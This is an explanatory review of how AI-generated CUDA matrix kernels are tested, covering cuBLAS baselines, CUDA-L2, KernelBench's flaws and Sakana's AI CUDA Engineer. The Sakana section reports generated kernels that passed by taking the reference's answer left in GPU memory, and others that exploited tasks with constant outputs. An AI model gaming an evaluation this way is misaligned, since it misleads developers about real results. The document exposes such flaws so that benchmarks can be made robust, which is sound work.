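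A small change in matrix shape can make cuBLAS switch to a different kernel. *Why Smaller Is Slower?* (2026) reports that increasing M from 1728 to 1729 made a cuBLAS call take about 30% longer, because the heuristic switched to an inefficient kernel. A generated kernel that took the same time at both sizes would appear about 30% better relative to cuBLAS at 1729. The paper also found that cuBLAS used one kind of kernel for dimensions divisible by 8, another for other even dimensions and a third for odd ones.

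Sometimes the library uses a poor kernel across a whole range of sizes. *cuBLAS batched FP32 SGEMM dispatcher picks suboptimal kernel on RTX 5090 (sm_120)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports that cuBLAS ran the same small-tile kernel for every batched fp32 product from 256 by 256 up to 8,192 by 8,192, keeping the arithmetic units only about 40% busy. On a related GPU, the same library file switched to larger tiles and reached 73%. A generated kernel could therefore beat cuBLAS easily on the RTX 5090 and lose to it on the other GPU.

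### CUDA-L2

The most extensive test of generated matrix-multiplication kernels against these libraries in 2025 covered a thousand sizes. In *CUDA-L2*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write fp16 kernels for the A100, with speed as the reward. They used every combination of M, N and K from ten values (64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 and 16,384), and the system tuned a separate kernel for each combination.

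The baselines differ in how well they choose a kernel. Besides PyTorch's `torch.matmul` and ordinary cuBLAS, Su and colleagues used cuBLASLt, a lower-level interface that lets the programmer select the algorithm. One cuBLASLt baseline took the library's first recommendation, and the other timed up to 100 candidates at each size and kept the fastest. For the three NVIDIA library baselines, they used the faster of two memory layouts. The table gives the average gain over all 1,000 sizes, first with runs back to back and then with idle intervals between them, as when a server waits for requests.

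| Baseline | Back to back | With idle intervals |
|---|---|---|
| torch.matmul | 22.0% | 28.7% |
| cuBLAS | 19.2% | 26.0% |
| cuBLASLt, first recommendation | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| cuBLASLt, fastest of up to 100 | 11.4% | 15.9% |

The new kernels are 19.2% faster than ordinary cuBLAS, but only 11.4% faster when cuBLAS uses the fastest of its own candidates, chosen by timing them. The ratio of these speedups, 1.192 to 1.114, suggests that better selection alone makes cuBLAS about 7% faster, close to the loss that NVIDIA reported for its recommender. The 11.4% figure better measures what the new kernels add.

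That average also hides how much the speedup fell with size, from about 1.4 for the smallest products to about 1.0 for the largest. The generated kernels were faster than the baseline at 79.3% to 95.7% of the thousand sizes, depending on the baseline, so they failed to beat the hardest one at about 200 sizes.

A good kernel design can depend heavily on a single matrix shape. For one kernel, with M = 8192, N = 512 and K = 2048, the system chose tiles 160 rows high and padded M with zeros to 8320, because 160 doesn't divide 8192. This beat the fastest cuBLASLt candidate by 15.2%. With 128-row tiles the gain was 0.4%, and with 256-row tiles the kernel was 15.7% slower.

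The round formula probably explains the ranking. If the tiles are 128 columns wide and each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors runs one tile at a time, the 160-row tiles number 52 × 4 = 208 and need two rounds. The 128-row tiles number 256 and need three. The 256-row tiles also need only two rounds, but each tile takes much longer. The ranking could easily change at another value of M.

The thousand sizes cover very few boundary cases. All ten values are multiples of 64, and any tile dimension that is a power of two either divides them exactly or is larger than they are. With 128-row tiles, for example, M = 64 half-fills a single tile, but no value of M fills several tiles and leaves another partly filled. That happens only with an unusual tile dimension, such as 160. Every row is also aligned for wide loads, and no dimension is 0 or 1. The largest matrix has 268 million elements, too few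 to overflow a 32-bit index.

The correctness checks were otherwise strict. Su and colleagues ran a memory checker and filled some test matrices with only zeros and ones. With these inputs, sums below 2,048 are exact in fp16, so the output had to match exactly, and missing even one product of two ones would cause a mismatch. But they checked each of the thousand kernels only at its own matrix size.

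SourcePulse's *CUDA-L2*, a summary of the project's code repository, suggests either padding the matrices with zeros or requesting a new kernel for sizes off the list. Padding can lose far more time than the kernel saves. A product with M = N = K = 1409 must grow to 2,048 in each dimension, which triples the arithmetic. The project's to-do list includes a denser set of sizes.

The list includes only some of the sizes used in open models such as Llama and Qwen, though Su and colleagues say it already covers those in the models' main layers. It includes the 4,096 of Llama-3-8B. It lacks 14,336 for the same model, and 5,120 and 17,408 for Qwen3-14B, all of which Siavashi and colleagues tabulate. The largest of these, 17,408, exceeds every size on the list. Padding a dimension from 14,336 to 16,384 adds 14% to the arithmetic, more than the average gain over the best cuBLASLt candidate.

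M is even harder to fix in advance because it depends on how much text the model is processing. During generation, M is roughly the number of requests in the batch, which is often below the list's minimum of 64. Padding adds less time at these small sizes because reading the weights already takes most of the time.

### Summarising speed across sizes

This table uses invented numbers for a kernel that is faster than its baseline at three matrix sizes and slower at the fourth.

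| M = N = K | Baseline (µs) | Kernel (µs) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 512 | 9 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 1024 | 15 | 12 | 1.25 |
| 4096 | 240 | 300 | 0.80 |

The mean speedup is 1.39, yet a program that makes one call at each size takes 321 microseconds with the new kernel and 270 with the old one. The geometric mean, 1.32, is the better average for ratios because it averages speedups of 2 and 0.5 to 1, whereas their ordinary mean is 1.25. But it still gives a saving of 3 microseconds at size 256 more weight than a slowdown of 60 microseconds at size 4096.

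A useful report gives the time and speedup at each size, the lowest speedup (here 0.80, at 4096), and the share of sizes at which the kernel beats the baseline (here three out of four). That share depends on which sizes the tester chose, and adding 64 and 128 to this table would probably raise it. If the tester knows how often a program uses each size, multiplying each time by its count and adding the results predicts the effect on that program better than any average of speedups.

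Results at each size also show where to use the kernel. Code that called it at the first three sizes and the baseline at 4096 would take 261 microseconds, a gain of about 3%, if choosing between them took no time. Su and colleagues also report results using the faster of their kernel and the baseline at each size. The speedup of such a combination over the baseline can't fall below 1, however slow the new kernel is at some sizes.

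*Joule is FLOP* (2026) is a good example of fuller reporting because it shows the speedup over the best cuBLAS kernel at every tested shape. It reports wins at 294 of 300. On an H100, the geometric mean gain is 6.64%, with wins at all 60 shapes. On an RTX PRO 6000, the gain is 2.12%, with wins at 59 shapes. These results show that the gains are small but consistent.

A kernel's advantage can also grow with matrix size, unlike CUDA-L2's. *FalconGEMM* (2026) tested AlphaTensor, Google DeepMind's AI-discovered method for multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications, in a comparison over 960 shapes. AlphaTensor exceeded the hardware's nominal peak at a few very large shapes, which is possible because the usual operation count includes multiplications that the method avoids. At small shapes it was often slower than standard multiplication.

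A kernel declared for a single shape needs to be tested only on that shape, and *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) defends such specialisation as the main source of a custom kernel's speed. If a kernel is meant for a wider range of sizes, the tests should include some sizes that were not used to tune it, as well as irregular ones such as 1409.

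## KernelBench and the AI CUDA Engineer: one size per task

Most published scores for generated kernels come from KernelBench, which gives each task one size. During 2025, several groups found kernels that passed its test but were wrong or much less impressive than their speedups suggested. The single size caused some of these errors, but the most publicised ones had other causes.

### Tasks and scores

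The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab divided KernelBench's 250 tasks into three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix products, convolutions and normalisations. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, such as a convolution followed by a bias and an activation function, which a good kernel can combine into one pass over the data. Level 3 has 50 whole networks, including the image classifier AlexNet and the small language model MiniGPT.

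Each task is a short PyTorch program that defines an operation. Its `get_inputs` function creates the input arrays, with dimensions that the lab chose by hand. The prompt contains the whole program, including the exact sizes, so the model can leave out bounds checks, use tiles that divide the matrix evenly, and write the dimensions into the kernel as constants. All five correctness checks use those same sizes.

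The benchmark's score, fast_p, combines correctness with speed:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup exceeds p) / (all tasks)

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and gets seven right, with speedups of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 3. Its fast_0, which ignores speed, is 70%. Its fast_1 is 40% and fast_2 is 10%. A very large speedup adds only one task to fast_1, so outliers affect the score less than they would affect a mean. But a kernel still counts toward fast_1 if it beats PyTorch at the stated size and loses at every other size.

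With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o1 had a fast_1 of 10%, 24% and 12% on levels 1, 2 and 3. Correctness alone no longer separates the best systems. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes cooperating agents that produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks, a fast_0 of 100% with each task tested at one size.

### What one matrix task can reveal

The fp32 product with M = N = 256 and K = 131,072 is a Level 1 task. If the kernel uses tiles of 32 by 32, or any other power of two up to 256, this shape can reveal:

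- **K used as the row length of B.** The kernel would look for row 1 of B where row 512 is, and from row 256 onwards it would read past the end of the array.
- **A whole row of A kept in shared memory.** One row takes half a megabyte, which is more than a multiprocessor's shared memory can hold.
- **A running total kept in fp16.** With normally distributed inputs, the rounding errors would typically reach about 20, in sums whose typical size is √131,072 ≈ 362.

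The same shape cannot reveal:

- **Wrong tile counts, missing bounds checks or a mishandled tail**, because the tiles divide all three dimensions.
- **M and N exchanged**, because they are equal.
- **Misaligned wide loads**, because every row length is a multiple of 8 and the arrays are fresh.
- **Ignored strides**, because both inputs are in ordinary row order.
- **Failures at 0, at 1, or when K is shorter than the pipeline.**
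- **Overflow of 32-bit positions**, because the largest arrays have only 33.5 million elements.

The lab's model-written example with 16 by 16 thread blocks is a solution to this task. It reads M, N and K from the arrays and checks bounds, so it should also work at sizes like 1000 or 1001. It ignores strides, so a transposed B would give a wrong product. KernelBench would give the same result if the model had left out the bounds checks or handled strides properly.

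The long sums also make the tolerance hard to set. A correct fp32 kernel that adds the 131,072 products in order typically has a rounding error of 0.001 to 0.002. It passes under the original tolerance, which allows an error of at least 0.01. Newer code uses a tolerance of 0.0001 for fp32, which would allow an error of only 0.0006 for an output of 5. About 700 of the 65,536 outputs are within 5 of zero, so the same correct kernel would probably fail.

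The shape is also unusual in what makes a kernel fast. Its output has only four tiles of 128 by 128, too few to fill the GPU, so a fast kernel has to use split-K. A large square product has enough tiles to fill the GPU without split-K, and combining the subtotals there could take more time than it saves.

### Flawed tasks and input values

Some tasks were poor tests for reasons unrelated to their shape. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes a kernel-writing agent built by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Before running the agent, METR reviewed the benchmark and removed 45 of the 250 tasks. Later accounts of the same review give the number as 43 or about 40.

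METR filtered the tasks by the output of the reference program. It removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can be large relative to the answer. It also removed those whose outputs hardly changed with the random seed or were nearly uniform along some dimension. METR repaired other tasks by varying the networks' weights.

One of its examples is relu(x − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the correct output is all zeros, so a kernel that returns zeros without reading the input would pass at every size. Only a test with input values above 2 would catch it.

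Another example, mean(softmax(x)), does depend on size. The n outputs of a softmax sum to 1, so their mean is 1/n whatever the inputs. A kernel that returns 1/n is correct at every size, but one that hardcodes the value for the tested n also passes and is wrong at any other n.

A related problem is that a larger size can weaken a correctness test when the kernel computes an average, because averages over large arrays barely vary between random draws. If two arrays contain independent normal values with variance 1, their mean squared difference is close to 2. With a million pairs, it typically differs from 2 by about 0.003, while the original tolerance allows 0.03, so a kernel that always returns 2 passes. With 100 pairs, it typically differs by about 0.3, and the same kernel would almost certainly fail within five draws.

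METR also replaced KernelBench's timing code with a standard function from Triton. METR discarded 17 solutions that used several CUDA streams (separate queues of GPU work) because it couldn't time them reliably. It kept the fixed shapes and listed them as a remaining limitation, calling them "representative of some but not all real-world use cases".

### What version 0.1 changed

*KernelBench v0.1*, published by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later in 2025, addressed many of these criticisms. It reported that dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks had finished within microseconds on an H100, so launching the kernel took much of the measured time. The lab changed the sizes so that each task in these levels would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

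The reference time for square matrix multiplication rose from 0.347 to 3.81 milliseconds, and the time for ReLU rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. If launching a kernel takes about 5 microseconds, the launch made up more than a third of the old ReLU time and less than a thousandth of the new one. The new timings are better for comparing how fast kernels compute, but less useful for judging performance on small arrays, where launch time still matters in real programs.

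The lab also added an optional function that draws inputs from several distributions, including heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones. The tasks still use a normal distribution by default.

The lab repaired many tasks. In one Level 2 pattern, for example, a softmax came after an average that left a single number, so every output was 1. The lab rearranged such sequences, but because real networks use some reductions and redundant operations, it kept some of those that METR had flagged.

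The repairs aimed to bring outputs into the range that suited the existing tolerance, and the release announced no new one. Each resized task had only one fixed size, so a kernel with no bounds checks could still pass if its tile sizes evenly divided the new dimensions.

The lab recommends comparing suspicious timings with the hardware's limits. It gives 0.138 milliseconds as the minimum time for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix product in bf16 on an H100 SXM5. A shorter time means the kernel skipped work or the time was measured incorrectly. The check works at any size, but it doesn't show whether the kernel is correct at untested sizes.

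### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for KernelBench. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described four stages. The system first rewrote each PyTorch module as a plain function, then translated the function into CUDA. It used the working kernel to start an evolutionary search for faster ones. Finally, it added examples from an archive of earlier kernels to its prompts.

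Lange and colleagues reported kernels at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch for 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 among those 186 and 1.34 over all 250. A few kernels were reported to be at least 50 times faster, including one for multiplication by a diagonal matrix. The company also released an archive of more than 17,000 kernels that it called verified, which other researchers later audited.

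Publicity focused on the largest speedups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted Sakana's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x", but also reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they cheated the evaluation. The test program ran the reference first and left its answer in GPU memory, so a kernel could end up with that answer as its own output without doing the full calculation, and appear correct and extremely fast.

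METR had run into the same problem in its own work. Its report of 14 February, six days before Sakana's announcement, describes removing one result that was "way too fast". METR believed the kernel's output array had reused the memory holding the reference's answer.

Sakana published a correction on 22 February, according to *AI CUDA Engineer*, a Japanese wiki page on Scrapbox. The technology site Hackster.io placed the text above its original story, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Sakana wrote that its system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and that it had since made its testing and timing code more robust. It promised a revised paper and wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers."

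Testing at more sizes would not have prevented this failure. If the test program runs the reference first each time, it leaves a new answer in memory at every size. Keeping the reference's output where the kernel cannot read it would fix the problem.

### How Zhu and colleagues reached 31%

The archive gave other researchers a large set of supposedly correct kernels to check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) used it to estimate how many incorrect kernels pass KernelBench's test.

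They sampled three generated kernels for each Level 1 task and asked the language model o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each flaw it found. They checked these tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer. They concluded that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues criticised KernelBench for testing only one shape per task, leaving out unusual memory layouts, and using random values that some operations barely respond to. The 31% estimate combines these causes without separate counts, so it does not show how many kernels failed because of input size.

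The example printed by Zhu and colleagues also looks doubtful. It is a kernel for layer normalisation, which rescales each row using its mean and variance. They say it reads uninitialised memory when a block has more threads than the row has elements. But in the printed code, every thread writes its partial sum to shared memory before any thread reads another's, and a thread with no elements writes zero. The sum is therefore correct if the launch reserves enough shared memory and the number of threads is a power of two. Other thread counts would lose part of the sum. The 31% comes from running tests, not from this example, but the example shows that checking by hand can also go wrong.

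Some of these failures also lie outside what KernelBench requires, since a kernel can meet every requirement of its task and still fail on a transposed array. Such failures matter more in an archive of "verified" kernels that other people may reuse or train models on.

### From 3.13 to 1.49

In September 2025, Sakana's researchers presented a new system and a new benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran the system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 of the original KernelBench, where the average speedup was 3.13. When they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, it fell to 1.49.

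Four of their five criteria resemble METR's. They excluded tasks whose outputs were tiny, varied too little between seeds, were too uniform, or hardly depended on the inputs. For the fifth, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find references that did unnecessary work.

Their lists contain 88 of the 200 tasks, 62 of them listed only because of the fifth criterion. One of these 62 is a matrix product followed by an addition and a ReLU, a common sequence in neural networks. Level 2 was designed largely to test combining such steps, so some of these exclusions are debatable. The 1.49 figure is an average over the remaining tasks and doesn't correct the results for the other 88.

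Both averages use one size per task, and none of the criteria concerns shape, so the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 does not measure how often kernels fail or slow down at other sizes.

Lange and colleagues give two kernels as examples of false speedups, which they put at 50 to 120 times. The first multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one and runs 51 times as fast as PyTorch. A diagonal matrix is zero off its diagonal, so the product only requires scaling each row by one number. The reference builds the full matrix and multiplies it in the ordinary way. For n by n matrices, this takes about n times as many operations, so the speedup tends to grow with size. The Stanford lab had presented a 13-fold speedup on a task of this kind as an interesting algorithmic optimisation. The saving is real, but the speedup mostly measures unnecessary work in the reference.

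The same kernel has a defect that does depend on size. Each block covers 128 columns, and when a block extends past the right edge, the kernel writes zeros instead of skipping the write. If the width is not a multiple of 128, those zeros land at the start of the next row and can overwrite correct values.

The second kernel is 124 times as fast as PyTorch on a Level 2 task. The task averages over channels, which leaves one number at each position, and then applies softmax. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the final output is the same constant for every input and every size. The kernel is much faster because it writes that constant and skips a long calculation that has no effect on the answer. In an ordinary mean over 200 tasks, this one result would contribute about 0.6.

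The table shows whether testing more sizes would expose each kind of error.

| Cause | Example | Would other sizes expose it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single size | Zeros written past the right-hand edge | Yes, at widths not divisible by 128 | Reading or proving the code |
| Input values | relu(x − 2) with inputs from 0 to 1 | No, the output is always zero | Some inputs above 2 |
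| Output that ignores its input | Softmax of one number | No, the output is always the same | Repairing the task |
| Constant that depends on size | Mean of a softmax, with 1/n stored as a number | Yes, as soon as n changes | Repairing the task |
| Wasteful reference | Full multiplication by a diagonal matrix | No, though the speedup changes | A better baseline |
| Answer left in memory | The flaw in Sakana's first evaluation | No, if the reference always runs first | Isolating the reference's output |
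| Faulty timing | Work on a stream the clock doesn't cover | Not reliably | Waiting for all streams; hardware limits |

### Several sizes and starting weights in robust-kbench

Robust-kbench has fewer tasks than KernelBench but tests each one more broadly. Its nine operations come from a small handwritten-digit classifier, the image network ResNet-18 and transformers such as Llama. Four of the tasks also cover the backward pass, which computes the gradients needed for training.

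A linear layer multiplies a batch of inputs by a matrix of weights and adds a bias. In its forward pass, M is the batch size, K the number of input features and N the number of output features. The benchmark's published correctness settings for this layer list values of 64 and 4 for M, 128 and 4,096 for K, and 10 and 4,096 for N.

The width of 10 makes this a much better test than one using only powers of two. Ten is not a multiple of 4, 8 or 32, so it can expose missing bounds checks. A row of ten fp32 numbers takes up 40 bytes, so a kernel that loads 16 bytes at a time would encounter misaligned rows. In the backward pass, one of the products sums over the output features, so the width also tests the tail of the sum. Another sums over the batch, which can have only four elements.

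These settings still include no odd dimension, no dimension of 0 or 1, and no size just above a multiple of the tile size. The inputs are also freshly created arrays, so the kernels aren't tested on slices.

The benchmark also varies the initial state, here the layer's starting weights. It uses two standard recipes for random weights, Kaiming for the output width of 10 and Xavier for the width of 4,096. This is meant to catch kernels that rely on particular weights. Both recipes use smaller weights for wider layers, which keeps the forward outputs around 1 or below. Rounding errors therefore stay small, so a strict tolerance is more practical than it would be for KernelBench's product with K = 131,072.

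A kernel must pass at all the sizes, initial states and random seeds, with both tolerances at 10⁻⁵. But Lange and colleagues optimised each kernel at a single setting, where they reported the mean time of 2,000 runs after 25 warm-up runs. They tested other shapes in a separate experiment, so the main speedups are for one size per task.

To save GPU time, the system also uses language models to screen kernels before running them. One checker looks for compilation errors (accuracy 0.82), another for memory errors (0.80) and a third for wrong numerical results (0.73).

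Lange and colleagues tuned each checker's prompt on 30 kernels, half of them correct, so guessing would score about 0.5. With so few kernels, an accuracy of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.86, and this range doesn't account for the tuning. The prompts also worked on about 20 kernels not used for tuning.

The checkers are more useful for screening kernels than for deciding whether they are correct. In each round, the system generates eight kernels, keeps the four that the checkers rate highest, and tests those on a GPU. For forward passes, screening raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. A checker that reads the code could in principle detect a missing bounds check without running the kernel at an awkward size, but at these accuracies it would also miss many errors and reject some correct kernels.

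## Planted bugs and the sizes that expose them

To measure how much extra sizes improve a test, a researcher needs kernels already known to be right or wrong. Dipankar Sarkar assembled such a set for two studies published in June 2026. He tested the kernels at many sizes in *The Correctness Illusion*, then compared seven ways of choosing the inputs in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*.

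### Sixteen correct kernels and ten wrong ones

The full set has 26 small kernels, 22 written in Triton and four in NumPy, a Python library that runs on the CPU. Sixteen are correct. Sarkar planted one bug in each of the other ten, imitating mistakes that language models make when they copy out a formula. The first experiment used 24 kernels, and the remaining pair, for flash attention (a memory-saving way to compute attention), came later.

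The failure counts below come from the first study. For two kernels, that study gives the failing sizes instead of a count. The last column follows from the formulas.

| Operation | Planted bug | Failures | When the bug does little or no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Factor of 0.5 left out | 29 of 30 | The correct answer is close to zero |
| SiLU | sigmoid(2x) instead of sigmoid(x) | 29 of 30 | x is zero or far from zero |
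| Leaky ReLU | Slope of 0.1 instead of 0.01 | 30 of 30 | No input is negative |
| RMSNorm | Square root left out | 30 of 30 | The mean square of the row is close to 1 |
| L2 norm | Square root left out | 30 of 30 | The sum of squares is close to 1 |
| Softmax (NumPy) | Unused slots leak into the sum | 10 of 30 | The row has no unused slots |
| Softmax (Triton) | Unused slots filled with 0 | 13 of 30 | The row has no unused slots, or its values are large |
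| Matrix product | Running total overwritten at each step | K above 1 | K = 1 |
| Attention | Scores not divided by √D | D of 8 or more | D = 1, or there is only one key |
| Flash attention | Earlier subtotals not rescaled | Not listed | All the keys fit in one block |

The first five bugs give wrong results at nearly every size. GELU, SiLU and leaky ReLU process each number separately, so the size of the array hardly matters. The two norms divide a whole row by the wrong amount, whatever its length.

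The other five bugs appear only at certain sizes. The softmax bugs appear only when a row leaves slots unused. The bugs in the matrix product and the two attention kernels appear only when the sizes are large enough for the missing step to matter. With a single key, for example, attention gives that key all the weight no matter how the scores are scaled.

### How the test chooses its inputs

Each kernel comes with a schema, a short description of its inputs using named dimensions. For a matrix product, the names are M, K and N. The test program picks one value for each name before building the arrays, so the matrices A and B always have the same K. If it drew the two K values independently from a list of five, four out of five pairs would be impossible to multiply.

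The lists mix ordinary and awkward sizes, such as {1, 3, 7, 256, 1025} for row length. The program derives its choices from a stored random seed, so anyone can repeat a failing case exactly. It can also shrink a failing input to a smaller one that still fails. For the Triton softmax bug, it produced a 1 by 1 by 3 array.

The reference computes in fp64, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant digits, then rounds the result to the kernel's dtype. This makes the reference's rounding error negligible next to the kernel's. The program accepts a kernel's output if every element is within a fixed absolute tolerance of the reference, with no relative term. It also checks the output for infinity and NaN.

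With these inputs, the test caught all nine bugs in the first experiment and passed all 15 correct kernels. Sarkar repeated it with the full set on five types of NVIDIA GPU, and each kernel got the same result on all five, so the results don't depend on one GPU model. The repetition didn't add any new kinds of bug, though.

### The softmax bug by hand

Softmax replaces each value x in a row with eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ over the row. Triton works on blocks whose length is a power of two, so a kernel puts a row of three values into four slots and has to fill the last slot. The correct filler is −∞, because e to the power −∞ is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The buggy kernel fills the slot with 0, which adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum.

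For the row (1, 2, 3):

- With −∞ in the unused slot, the sum is 2.718 + 7.389 + 20.086 = 30.193, and the outputs are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.
- With 0 in the unused slot, the sum is 31.193, and the outputs are 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644.

The wrong outputs add up to 0.968 instead of 1. The missing 0.032 belongs to the fourth slot, which the kernel never writes out. A row of 4 or 256 values has no unused slots, so the kernel never uses the filler and the answer is correct for every possible input.

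An awkward size does not always expose the bug, because the error also depends on the input values. The rows (1, 2, 3), (8, 9, 10) and (−7, −6, −5) have the same correct softmax, since only the differences between values matter. The extra 1 in the sum changes the largest output by 0.021 in the first row, by 0.00002 in the second and by 0.66 in the third.

A longer row can hide the bug too. If the kernel pads 1,025 values to 2,048 slots, each of the 1,023 extra slots adds 1 to the sum. With values drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, as in Sarkar's ordinary runs, the correct sum is about 1.1 million. The largest output is about 0.02, and the bug changes it by less than 0.00002. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) lists tolerances of 0.0001 for several operations in fp32 and 0.02 for softmax in fp16, so a test at 1,025 would probably not reveal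 the bug in either format.

The kernel failed 13 of 30 cases with mixed sizes, 6 of 10 with only boundary sizes, and 0 of 10 with only regular sizes. Padding may explain these counts. A row of one value needs no padding if the block has one slot, so size 1 might not expose the bug. If sizes 3 and 7 always exposed it and sizes 1, 256 and 1025 never did, the expected counts would be 12 of 30 for mixed sizes, between 6 and 7 of 10 for boundary sizes, and none for regular sizes.

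### Seven ways to choose inputs

The second study ran every kernel eight times under each of seven strategies, with the same tolerances. This gave 80 runs on buggy kernels and 128 on correct ones per strategy. The boundary strategy used row lengths of 1, 3 and 7, and the regular strategy used 128, 256 and 512.

| Strategy | What it changes | Buggy runs caught | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
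| Default | Nothing: mixed sizes, values from −10 to 10 | 57 (71%) | 0 |
| Boundary | Only small, awkward sizes | 62 (78%) | 0 |
| Regular | Only powers of two | 51 (64%) | 0 |
| fp32 only | One dtype | 59 (74%) | 0 |
| fp16 only | One dtype | 59 (74%) | 3 (2%) |
| NaN-injected | 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 75 (94%) | 93 (73%) |
| Adversarial | Zeros, tiny, huge and non-finite values | 79 (99%) | 120 (94%) |

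The 78% for boundary sizes is a share of runs, not of distinct bugs. Sarkar reports that every strategy caught the five size-independent bugs every time, which adds 40 successful runs to each strategy's score. In the other 40 runs, boundary sizes caught the bug in 22, the default mixture in 17 and regular sizes in 11.

The difference between regular and boundary sizes is clearest on the two softmax kernels, where regular sizes exposed the planted bugs in none of 16 runs and boundary sizes exposed them in 13. More runs at 128, 256 or 512 would not have helped, because rows of those lengths fill their blocks exactly.

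Boundary sizes did worse on attention, catching the missing √D in two of eight runs, while the default mixture caught it in four. For flash attention, subtracting the published counts from the totals suggests that boundary sizes caught the bug in one run of eight and the default mixture in three. Very small arrays often have too few keys, or too small a D, for these bugs to matter. The overwritten total in the matrix product is harmless only when K = 1, because there is then only one product to add, yet the study's introduction gives K = 1 as a size that reveals it.

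Sarkar recommends boundary sizes as the routine test. The five-run difference between boundary sizes and the default mixture is too small to show which is better overall, and the results for individual bugs support testing both small and large sizes.

### Why adversarial values reject correct kernels

The adversarial strategy draws values from five groups: zeros, numbers near the smallest the dtype can represent, numbers near a tenth of the largest, numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and infinity or NaN. If an input contains NaN, the correct output usually does too. Sarkar's program counted any output containing NaN as a failure, even when the reference produced NaN in the same place.

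A rejection under this strategy is therefore very weak evidence of a bug. The strategy rejected 79 runs of buggy kernels and 120 runs of correct ones, so only 40% of its rejections were of buggy kernels. Buggy kernels made up 38% of all runs, so rejecting runs at random would have done almost as well. The 99% can't be read as the share of bugs that adversarial values find, because many of those runs may have failed only because they contained NaN.

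Sarkar proposes accepting NaN when the reference also gives NaN. This would remove the main cause of the false rejects, but very large finite values can also cause them. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) multiplied the mixed-sign inputs to a 4,096-term sum by 300, and a correct fp32 kernel's error exceeded KernelBench's tolerance. The rounding errors grew with the inputs, but some outputs stayed small because positive and negative terms cancelled.

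Du and colleagues also rebuilt Sarkar's test and counted 107 rejections of correct kernels. Their version drew values whose magnitudes spanned six powers of ten, while Sarkar's ordinary runs used values between −10 and 10. Their count shows that extreme values can make the test reject correct kernels, but it doesn't contradict Sarkar's finding of zero false rejections with ordinary values.

### Did the buggy kernels pass an ordinary test?

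*The Correctness Illusion* reports that all nine buggy kernels in its first experiment passed an ordinary check at one fixed size. This result, recorded in a column headed "bench", is the basis for the paper's title, but the paper doesn't give the size, inputs or tolerance used in the check.

The claim is plausible for the softmax kernels, whose output is correct at size 256, but much less plausible for the five bugs that don't depend on size. For example, the GELU kernel returns exactly twice the right answer. At x = 1 it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, an error of 0.84, while KernelBench's original tolerance allows 0.018.

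The missing square root in RMSNorm should also be obvious. RMSNorm divides each value by the square root of the row's mean square. With values between −10 and 10, the mean square is about 33 and its root about 5.8, so an input of 10 should become 1.73. The buggy kernel divides by 33 and returns 0.30. The error is more than 50 times what KernelBench's original tolerance allows.

Inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, which are common, could hide this bug because the mean square of a long row is close to 1, and so is its square root. With a single row of 4,096 such values, the wrong kernel would pass at the original tolerance roughly three times in four. An array with hundreds of rows would almost certainly expose the bug, because some row would have a mean square far enough from 1 to fail.

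Sarkar explains that the ordinary check missed these bugs because it used one shape and its absolute tolerance was larger than the error. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, found one such tolerance, set to 10,000, in a test in Liger-Kernel, a library of kernels for training language models. But a tolerance that accepts a doubled answer is a problem at every size, and KernelBench's tolerance is far stricter.

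Sarkar's second study also weakens the explanation, because its tests caught all five bugs in every run at regular sizes. With the same values and tolerances, a test at one regular size would have been enough, so the "bench" column is not evidence that a fixed size hides these bugs.

### The KernelMutate rerun

An independent group, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), later tested the same 26 kernels in *KernelMutate*. They adapted eleven testing strategies to Sarkar's set, again with an fp64 reference, and all eleven caught all ten bugs. One of the eleven, which was close to KernelBench's original five-draw check, rejected none of the correct kernels. Their version of Sarkar's own test also caught all ten bugs and rejected no correct kernels.

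This conflicts with a column in which every buggy kernel passes, but the rerun's five draws may have covered several sizes. Li and colleagues list two cases for the attention kernel with different random seeds, and the query matrix has one row in the first and eight in the second. If each draw took a row length from {1, 3, 7, 256, 1025} and only 3 and 7 exposed the Triton softmax bug, five draws would miss it with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

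The rerun is most informative about the size-independent bugs, which an ordinary tolerance catches easily. It doesn't show that testing only at size 256 would catch the softmax bugs, and the arithmetic rules out catching the Triton one at that size.

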